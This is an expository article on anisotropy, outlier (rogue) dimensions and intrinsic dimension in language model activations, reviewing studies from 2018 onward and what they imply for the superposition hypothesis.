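# Low intrinsic dimension and anisotropy in language model activations, and what they mean for superposition

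## Activations, features and three ways to measure their shape

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The activations for many tokens form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers have been measuring the shape of that cloud since about 2018.

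Measurements of language model activations show that unrelated tokens often have activations pointing in similar directions, and that the cloud of activations has far fewer degrees of freedom than the space around it. Separate research on what activations represent relies on the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that these vectors carry many more separate pieces of information than they have dimensions. Whether the measurements conflict with this hypothesis depends a good deal on what each one captures, because the common measures give different results even for simple artificial clouds.

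### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

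x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and layers pass information to one another through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Transformers have activations elsewhere too, but most work on the shape of activations concerns the residual stream.

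The additive design gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role. If we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step at the entrance to each block, we could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs. Individual coordinates do matter inside the feedforward block, where a non-linear function acts on each number separately. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for those numbers. In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream also behave differently from the rest, although the rotation argument gives no reason to expect this.

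### A feature as a direction

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the sentence being a question. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a furriness direction. If an activation has a large projection onto that direction, the model is representing the input, at that layer, as strongly involving furriness.

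Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as a formula. Feature i has a direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength aᵢ, and the activation is

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

The strengths can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text, but the activation is a linear function of the strengths. A later layer reads off a feature by taking the dot product of x with a suitable direction. Multiplying x by a weight matrix computes dot products of this kind.

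The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger benchmark. They also describe an experiment on a small GPT trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which read a property off as a weighted sum of the coordinates, distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when classifying stones as "mine" or "yours". So whether the board appeared to be represented linearly depended on which property the researchers took to be the feature.

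Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third as a working definition. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. They also list counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature is a direction, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weak claim that some features are directions, but that claim is also very hard to refute.

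### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If each feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions could carry at most 4,096 features, which seems few for a model that can write about most subjects. The stream also has to carry the output of many neurons. A feedforward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons up to that point outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1.

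According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than there are dimensions by assigning them nearly orthogonal directions. These directions overlap slightly, which causes small errors when features are read out.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes this plausible. Let u and v be random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If we rotate the space so that v lies along an axis, the cosine is u's coordinate on that axis. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine averages 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. At d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

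Large overlaps are rare. A standard bound puts the chance that a random pair of directions has a cosine beyond ±ε at no more than 2·exp(−dε²/2). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is less than 3 in a billion, so we can expect no pair among 20,000 random directions, about five times the number of dimensions, to overlap by more than 0.1. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number of directions to more than 10¹⁷. Reading features back out is a stricter requirement than fitting the directions in, but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that exponentially many features can still be read out if few of them are active at once.

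That condition, sparsity, matters as much as near-orthogonality. Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, along random directions in d dimensions. The readout of any one feature then includes a small contribution from each of the others, called interference. Together, these contributions add noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is 0.11 against a signal of 1, and a threshold can filter out most of it. With 4,000 active features, the noise is about as large as the signal.

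None of this shows that language models use the available room. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that the world might contain ten million features and a model of width 10,000 might represent ten of them. The title refers to the common mistake of conflating superposition with polysemanticity. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is only one possible explanation. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks but said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Finding nearly orthogonal concept directions in a model doesn't settle much either. Lee and colleagues describe how such claims lost force once other researchers observed that random concept vectors in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly orthogonal.

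### Mean cosine

The measure behind the earliest findings is the average cosine similarity between activations of randomly paired tokens:

mean cosine = average over pairs i ≠ j of (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (|xᵢ| |xⱼ|)

The mean cosine would be close to 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions. A high value is one sign of anisotropy, the uneven use of directions. For a large sample, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average activation, when each activation is first scaled to length 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) derive this relation in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a study of how similar different language models' answers are.

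So the mean cosine depends only on how strongly the activations share a common direction, not on how they scatter around it. A low value doesn't prove that they are spread evenly. If half the activations pointed one way along a single line through the origin and half pointed the other way, their mean cosine would be about 0, just as it would be if they were spread evenly in all directions.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

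To count the directions along which activations vary, one subtracts the mean activation, computes the covariance matrix and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. These are the variances along the cloud's principal directions, and in descending order they make up the covariance spectrum. The participation ratio condenses the spectrum into one number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

It equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. In between, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) puts it, the ratio is the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum. Effective rank serves the same purpose by way of entropy. With pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, the share of the variance along direction i,

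effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The participation ratio and the effective rank can differ widely when the spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 999 others divide the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4.0 and the effective rank is 63, while the ordinary rank of the covariance, which counts every direction with any variance, is 1,000. The participation ratio can never exceed the ordinary rank, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" version of that rank. The gap between 4 and 1,000 matters for superposition because a direction with little variance can still carry a feature that the model uses.

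Both counts leave out the mean, which the first step subtracts. They measure how many linear directions the cloud extends along, so they can't distinguish a cloud that fills those directions from one that curves through them. Both also depend on sample size. A covariance matrix estimated from N activations has rank at most N − 1, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes of its own measurements, so 500 activations cannot give a participation ratio above 499, however wide the model is.

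### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball takes up three dimensions, yet two numbers still locate any point on it. The definition rests on how quickly neighbours accumulate. Around a typical point, count the data points N(r) within a small radius r. If

N(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ

then the intrinsic dimension is m. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by eight in a solid. Practical estimators work from the distances between nearest neighbours.

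The distinction between the two kinds of dimension is well established in neuroscience. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) call the linear kind "embedding dimensionality". In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) point out that tens of millions of neurons in the human motor areas control at most a few hundred muscles, so the neurons must vary together and their activity should have a low dimension. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* that the intrinsic dimension can indicate the minimum number of variables that the activity encodes. They add that studies use different and potentially unreliable estimators, which may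 be one reason some report low-dimensional activity and others high-dimensional activity.

The intrinsic dimension does not depend on the cloud's position, and it does not measure how many linear directions the cloud spans. It is also local, so it gives little information about how different regions of the cloud relate to one another.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) use "intrinsic dimension" in a different sense in their well-known paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They mean the number of trainable parameters needed to fine-tune a model, or adapt it to a task through further training, when all changes to the weights must stay within a small random subspace. As few as 200 parameters can be effective on some tasks, according to a summary by the SFU NatLang Lab (2021). This number describes changes to the weights and has no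 direct bearing on how many coordinates describe the activations. A model could have a low value of one and a high value of the other.

### How the measures come apart

Suppose a cloud of points has 768 dimensions, the width of several small language models. Every coordinate varies independently with variance 1, and one has mean 100 while the rest have mean 0. The dot product of two random points averages 100² = 10,000, and the squared length of a point averages 10,000 + 768 = 10,768. The mean cosine is therefore about 10,000/10,768, or 0.93, and by that measure the points lie in a narrow cone. Yet subtracting the mean removes the offset, and the participation ratio is then 768, the highest possible value. Without subtracting the mean, the ratio would be 1.16.

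Suppose instead that the unusual coordinate has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean cosine falls to 0 because positive and negative values cancel. The correctly computed participation ratio is 1.16 because one direction accounts for 93% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is 768 in both clouds because all the coordinates still vary independently.

A curve can produce the opposite disagreement. Let a single number t run once round a circle, and place a point at

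(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 384t, sin 384t)

These 768 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is again 768. But t alone determines the position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

| Cloud in 768 dimensions | Mean cosine | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates with variance 1 | 0 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
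| The same, with 100 added to one coordinate | 0.93 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| The same, with one coordinate's standard deviation raised to 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 768 |
| The winding curve | 0 | 768 | 768 | 1 |

These values are exact for the whole distributions, but estimates from samples can be misleading, especially for the curve. It is about 27,000 units long, while two random points on it are only about 28 units apart in a straight line. Among a hundred sampled points, most would therefore have no close neighbour along the curve, and an estimator would have little chance of detecting that the curve is one-dimensional.

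Such disagreements occur in real data. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, 50 times per topic, and converted the answers into vectors with a text-embedding model. These vectors represent whole answers, so they are not residual stream activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the twelve topics, time had the highest mean cosine within each model, 0.854 on average, and also the highest participation ratio. Four in five answers compared time to a river, so the vectors were close together, but the small remaining variation was spread over many directions.

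Papers also define anisotropy in different ways. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) defines it as the share of the variance along the largest principal direction, after subtracting the mean. For the cloud with the offset of 100, that share is 1/768, or about 0.001, while the mean cosine is 0.93. One paper could therefore correctly report almost no anisotropy and another almost total anisotropy for the same activations.

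### The apparent conflict

If activations fill so little of the space, where do the many features fit? On the linear account, an activation is a sum of feature directions. If a model has tens of thousands of nearly orthogonal directions in 4,096 dimensions, one would expect its activations on sufficiently varied text to spread through most of those dimensions.

A high mean cosine is the weakest reason to doubt this, because it can come from a constant vector that the model adds to every activation. The cloud with the offset has a mean cosine of 0.93 but still varies freely in every direction.

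A low participation ratio is harder to dismiss. Suppose nearly all the variance lies along 40 directions. The features might all lie within that 40-dimensional subspace, where they would interfere more, because the cosines between random directions there have a standard deviation of 1/√40, or 0.16, about ten times the figure for 4,096 dimensions. Or most features might point elsewhere and contribute little variance because they are rare or weak. We can't tell which is true from the participation ratio alone.

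An intrinsic dimension in the tens means that a few dozen numbers describe how activations vary near any one of them. Thousands of features that could all change independently there would need thousands of numbers, so the question is how many can change there at once. A low intrinsic dimension does not mean that different texts have the same activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compared continuations of 100 prompts and found that the smallest distance between their activations tended to be larger at layers where the intrinsic dimension was lower (a correlation of −0.60).

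An early form of the puzzle appears in the 2021 paper that popularised the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings, the vectors that start the stream, lie mostly in a small fraction of its dimensions. They took the remaining dimensions to be free for later layers to store information in.

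## Random tokens found to point in similar directions (2018 onward)

Researchers first noticed the uneven use of directions in static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) examined several sets of these vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, each with 300 dimensions. In every set, the average vector was far from zero, at between about a sixth and a half the length of a typical word vector. When Mu and Viswanath subtracted this average, much of the remaining variation lay along roughly ten directions.

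This contradicted a theory of why word vectors work, which assumed that they point evenly in all directions. If they do, then the sum

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v_w), over all words w

has nearly the same value for every vector c of length 1. Mu and Viswanath used the smallest value of Z divided by the largest as a measure of isotropy, with 1 as a perfect score. Expanding the exponential shows what a perfect score requires:

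Z(c) = number of words + Σ c · v_w + ½ Σ (c · v_w)² + …

The first sum is the same for every c only if the vectors average to zero, and the second only if they extend equally far in all directions. Their correction addresses the first condition by subtracting the average vector, and the second by removing each vector's components along the top few principal directions (about one for every hundred dimensions). The correction raised the measure from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

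They then checked how well cosines between word vectors matched human judgements of similarity on seven datasets. The correction improved word2vec's scores on all seven and GloVe's on six, but GloVe's score on the seventh fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The average gain was about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is surprising because people who simplify data usually keep the directions with the most variance and discard those with the least. But the highest-variance directions here largely encoded how common a word was, which is of little help in judging what it means.

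### How training can push rare words together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, reported a stronger effect in models trained to generate text, where most of the learned word vectors ended up in a narrow cone. These models used weight tying, which means the model uses the same vector to read a word and to predict it.

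The explanation lies in the softmax, the function that turns the model's final activation h into a probability for each word:

p(w | h) = exp(h · v_w) / Σ exp(h · v_u), summing over all words u

Training reduces −log p for the word that actually came next. Differentiating this loss gives the update to each word vector, where η is a small step size:

- if w came next, v_w changes by +η (1 − p(w | h)) h
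- if w did not come next, v_w changes by −η p(w | h) h

So each step pulls one word's vector towards h and pushes every other word's vector away from it. Common words are pulled enough to offset the pushes, but a word that never occurs in the training text is only pushed away.

If every h has a positive component along some direction u, those pushes add up along −u rather than cancelling out, as they would if the activations pointed in all directions. Moving an unused word further along −u then always lowers the loss a little more. Nothing in the loss distinguishes one unused word from another, so they all drift in the same direction.

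Much the same thing happens to rare words. Early in training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each word a probability of about 1/50,000. For a word that occurs once in ten million tokens, the pushes then have a combined weight of about 200 for every pull of weight 1. The pushes weaken as the model learns that the word is rare, but by then they have already moved its vector.

Gao and colleagues argued that the cone greatly limits what word vectors can represent. To counter this, they penalized cosine similarity between word vectors, which gave better results than baseline methods in their language modelling and translation experiments. Their account covers the vectors at the model's input and output but doesn't directly explain what happens in the layers between.

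### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured those layers in ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks, and in 12-layer versions of two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosines between the vectors for 1,000 random word occurrences from a collection of benchmark sentences.

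In GPT-2, the mean cosine was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Values in BERT and ELMo also tended to rise with depth, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher value than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's spelling alone, did not show the effect. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and suggested that this is inherent to the way models add context to words, or at least a by-product of it.

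The values were much higher than those for static vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured mean cosines of 0.10 and 0.13 for two sets of static vectors, compared with 0.40 to 0.98 in the two most anisotropic layers of each of four transformers. They traced most of the similarity in these layers to a few coordinates.

Describing activations as lying in a cone can be misleading in high dimensions. If the mean cosine between random activations is m, the average cosine between an activation and the shared direction is √m. At m = 0.99, a typical activation is about 6° from the shared direction. At m = 0.6, it is about 39° away, so the cone isn't very narrow, and 40% of the activation's squared length could be spread over all the other dimensions.

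The cone makes raw cosines hard to interpret. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are, even though 0.95 seems to show that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity score. After this adjustment, occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's last layer were barely more alike than unrelated words.

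### Clusters within the cone

A single average describes the activations poorly if they form several separate clusters. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and argued that the activations are isotropic within them. After they centered each cluster on its own mean, its members no longer shared a direction. Ding and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, inferred that models may already be able to use the full capacity of the space, so correcting for anisotropy would add little.

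Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, only partly confirmed the finding. They also divided the activations into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. This made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it. They suggested the contradiction might come from the earlier work's use of cosine similarity.

There is good reason to suspect this. For any n vectors that sum to zero,

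Σ xᵢ · xⱼ over pairs i ≠ j = |Σ xᵢ|² − Σ |xᵢ|² = −Σ |xᵢ|²

The average dot product between different vectors is therefore slightly below zero, and it approaches zero as n grows. If the vectors have similar lengths, the same is true of their mean cosine whatever the cluster's shape, even if it is stretched out along a single line. A mean cosine near zero is almost automatic after centering, so it is little evidence that a cluster is spread evenly across directions. The results for BERT and RoBERTa under a different measure are better evidence, but they don't extend to GPT-2.

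### Rare words or sharp attention

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) describes how Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) connected the two lines of work. By their account, constantly pushing rare words makes all the representations drift in a common direction, and subtracting the average leaves them almost perfectly isotropic.

Godey and colleagues found anisotropy in models that read text as characters or bytes, which suggests that rare words are not the whole cause. There are only 256 possible bytes, so such a model has no long list of rare words to push away. All the models they tested had substantial mean cosines in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed to have even higher values.

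The effect also occurs outside text. In three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for image transformers were mixed: most had high values in some layers, but ViT had low values in every layer and MiT appeared isotropic. Most of the convolutional image networks tested were also isotropic. So rare words can't be the only cause, but the exceptions among image transformers are evidence against calling anisotropy "inherent", as the paper's title does.

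They propose attention as the alternative. An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to. It divides the dot products q · k by a constant and applies a softmax, which gives the weights that set how much the head draws from each token. Attention is sharp when nearly all the weight goes to a few tokens.

Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block, set up as in BERT, and added the same random vector to all its inputs. Attention became sharper as this vector got longer, although short vectors had little effect. The outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the vector's length. They then examined checkpoints of a BERT-type model from different stages of training. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in either the same or opposite directions,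 which makes their dot product large in magnitude. Attention also grew sharper overall during training.

However, alignment between these averages can't sharpen attention on its own. If k̄ is the average key, the score for token j is

q · kⱼ = q · k̄ + q · (kⱼ − k̄)

The first term is the same for every j, and adding the same number to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. A long average query can sharpen attention because it magnifies the differences between keys along its direction. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect. Godey and colleagues say that they have shown a correlation and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy. The first version of their paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), left open whether drift leads to sharp attention or training for sharp attention leads to drift. In the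 later study of training, the two develop together, so the order is still unclear.

They also question whether anisotropy always comes from a common drift, because in some models, including HuBERT and one character-level model, the mean cosine did not correlate across layers with the length of the average activation. But the activations in these models could still share a direction. The mean cosine ignores the lengths of the activations, so if they grow longer with depth, their average can grow too while the mean cosine stays the same. In a large sample, a high mean cosine is impossible without a shared direction.

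### Different answers for the same family of models

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported isotropic embedding spaces in the larger models of Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. In their view, this finding calls earlier assumptions about anisotropy into question and gives researchers isotropic models to compare with anisotropic ones.

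A later measurement appears to show the opposite. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found a mean cosine of around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, against around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. All three models have 4,096 dimensions, and the values changed little from layer to layer until the last one. Even 0.2 is well above the average of 0 that evenly spread directions would give.

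Several differences in method could reconcile the two findings on Pythia:

- **Layer.** Pythia's mean cosine drops sharply in the last layer, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to a final normalisation step applied only there. A study of the model's final output could therefore find it far more isotropic than a study of the layers before.
- **Centering.** Schulte and Rügamer do not mention subtracting the mean before computing cosines. Doing so would bring the value close to 0 for any model whose activations have similar lengths, and measures based on the covariance subtract the mean as a matter of course.
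- **Choice of tokens.** They used only the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, so no two activations came from the same text. They note that Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) saw cosines increase through the layers of a Llama model when comparing tokens within a single prompt, which share much of their context.

The layer and the centering seem more likely explanations, since either can greatly lower the value without any change to the model. Neither explains the gap between Pythia and the other two, because Schulte and Rügamer treated all three the same way. Weight tying doesn't explain it either, because all three models keep separate vectors for reading and predicting words. Apparently, language models of similar size can differ widely in how strongly their activations share a direction.

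### IsoScore

Part of the disagreement comes from using the mean cosine to measure isotropy, since it misses uneven variance around the mean. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2022) designed IsoScore to measure this unevenness directly. IsoScore takes the vector of variances along the principal directions, rescales it to a fixed norm, and measures its distance from the all-ones vector. It then converts that distance into a score from 0 (all the variance lies along one direction) to 1 (every direction has the same variance).

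The squared distance works out as 2d − 2√(d · PR), where d is the number of dimensions and PR is the participation ratio. Substituting this into the remaining steps reduces the whole procedure to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore is thus the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Of the artificial clouds in 768 dimensions, the one with 100 added to a coordinate scores 1, and the one with a coordinate's standard deviation raised to 100 scores 0.0002. The mean cosine ranks them in the opposite order. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses its directions evenly needs both measures, or one like Mu and Viswanath's ratio, which responds to both a shifted mean and a stretched coordinate.

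Because the participation ratio depends on sample size, 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions can't have an IsoScore above 0.12, even if the model uses every direction equally.

### Whether anisotropy does harm

Many researchers have treated isotropy as a goal. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed training the output word vectors so that their singular values, which reflect how far the vectors extend in each direction, fall off slowly. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes degeneration, the tendency of language models to produce dull and repetitive text, to anisotropy. It combines a training method that makes token vectors easier to tell apart with a matching way of choosing the next token, and both automatic and human evaluations favoured the results. But this training changes much more than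 the mean direction, so better text doesn't establish that anisotropy caused the repetition.

A constant offset shared by all activations can mislead people who compare them by cosine similarity without necessarily harming the model. Subtracting a constant vector from every activation loses no information, and a later layer with a bias term can do the same subtraction. So when centering improves similarity scores, the information was already in the activations, and cosine similarity was a poor way to compare them before centering.

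Raw cosines can still be useful for ranking, because a shared direction raises them all but leaves small differences between them. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, used a strongly anisotropic speech model to search for spoken words in Spanish recordings. For each of 300 spoken queries, they took 1,000 sentences, ten of which contained the word, and ranked them by similarity. With the best layer, 54.7% of the top ten results were correct on average, compared with 16.8% for standard acoustic features. The search still worked with the last layers, where the anisotropy was strongest.

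Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may help a model by allowing sharp attention. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested whether isotropy improves performance. They developed a version of IsoScore that is reliable on small batches and added it to the training objective to make models more or less isotropic. Less isotropy improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried.

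This is the most direct evidence against isotropy as a general goal, because they deliberately both increased and decreased it. But they varied how evenly the variance was spread across directions, whereas Gao and colleagues were concerned with word vectors crowding into a cone. A model could benefit from concentrating its variance in fewer directions and still be better off without a large shared offset.

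## A few coordinates found to cause the similarity (2020 onward)

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so a few coordinates that contribute very large terms can make the total high. The similarity Ethayarajh measured between random activations could therefore be high even if the whole cloud was not narrow. In 2020 and 2021, three groups working separately found such coordinates in trained transformers. Researchers call them rogue dimensions or outlier dimensions, meaning coordinates whose mean or variance far exceeds the others' across most tokens.

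### Fixed outliers in BERT and RoBERTa

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, collected over 3.5 million activations from each of BERT and RoBERTa, with 768 coordinates per activation. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of activations. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every activation, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%.

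They traced these values to position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to their input to mark where each token stands in the text. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 was also the highest in nearly all position embeddings. In BERT, only the embedding for the first position had an extreme value in coordinate 557, yet after the first normalisation step every token had one. Luo and colleagues therefore suggested that layer normalisation spreads the value to all tokens. This step rescales a vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then adjusts each coordinate:

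yᵢ = γᵢ · x̂ᵢ + βᵢ

The scale γᵢ and bias βᵢ are learned and are the same for every token, so a large βᵢ puts a large value in coordinate i of every activation. This is one way individual coordinates can become special, because the argument that the residual stream can be freely rotated ignores layer normalisation. Later work suggests the optimizer is another cause.

To test the link with position, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch twice, once with position embeddings and once without. The model with them developed a rogue dimension at coordinate 81, so the location depends on the training run. The other model developed none, but this may be because it learned so little. It had no information about word order, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model with position embeddings. Position embeddings also can't be the general cause,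 because Llama, Mistral and Pythia have rogue dimensions too, even though they handle position inside the attention blocks and add no position vector to the residual stream.

When Luo and colleagues set the rogue dimensions to zero, the mean cosine in both models fell close to zero. Cosines between sentence vectors also agreed better with human ratings on all seven datasets. On one of them, BERT's agreement score rose from 58.6 to 63.1. Averages of static GloVe vectors still did better than both models on four of the seven, so rogue dimensions were only part of the problem.

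### Cosine as a sum over coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel measured exactly how much each coordinate contributes. For two activations u and v,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), over all coordinates i

A coordinate's contribution is its term in this sum, averaged over random pairs, and the contributions add up to the mean cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the mean cosine.

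They applied this to 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict tokens in varying orders. In XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% of the mean cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In layer 12, the top coordinate supplied 97.3% and had an average value of 180.0, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two sets of static word vectors, no coordinate supplied more than 11%.

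After they removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine, it was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They concluded that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space. That is a reasonable conclusion from the mean cosine, though a value of 0.25 still indicates some shared direction.

### A large mean and a large variance

A coordinate can supply most of the mean cosine without affecting which pairs look more similar than others. Suppose it has the same value c in every activation, and the rest of each activation is a vector y of length L. Then

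cos(u, v) = (c² + L² · cos(y, y′)) / (c² + L²)

Increasing c moves all the cosines towards 1, but it doesn't change their order. The correlation between the cosines with and without the coordinate is exactly 1.

Now suppose the coordinate is +10 in half of the activations and −10 in the other half, while 767 other coordinates vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean cosine is 0. But for any pair, the unusual coordinate adds either +100 or −100 to the dot product, while the other 767 together typically change it by about 28. Whether two activations look similar therefore depends almost entirely on this coordinate, even though it has only 12% of the total variance.

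So Timkey and van Schijndel also measured how well the cosines after removing the top contributor predicted the original ones, using r², the squared correlation between the two sets. r² is 1 for the constant coordinate above and 0.07 for the one that switches between +10 and −10.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
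| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which pairs looked similar. The coordinate removed from XLNet must be far below 180 for some tokens, because if it were 180 for every token, the mean cosine would be about 0.99 rather than 0.88.

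GPT-2's last layer shows that the two effects can come from different coordinates. The top coordinate supplied three-quarters of the mean cosine, but removing it left most of the pattern intact. The next two supplied only 21% between them, yet removing them as well lowered r² to 0.232. (The paper gives identical values for removing three and five coordinates in every transformer layer, so one of these columns may be wrong.)

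Luo and colleagues had described the outlier values as varying little from token to token. This can be consistent with the result for BERT because a large mean magnifies the effect of small variations. If two tokens have values μ + δ and μ + δ′ in a coordinate, the product of these values differs from μ² by about μ(δ + δ′), which can exceed the combined contribution of hundreds of ordinary coordinates.

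### Why standardization helps

Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardize each coordinate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

The subtraction removes a large mean and the division removes a large variance. A rogue dimension then counts as one coordinate among 768.

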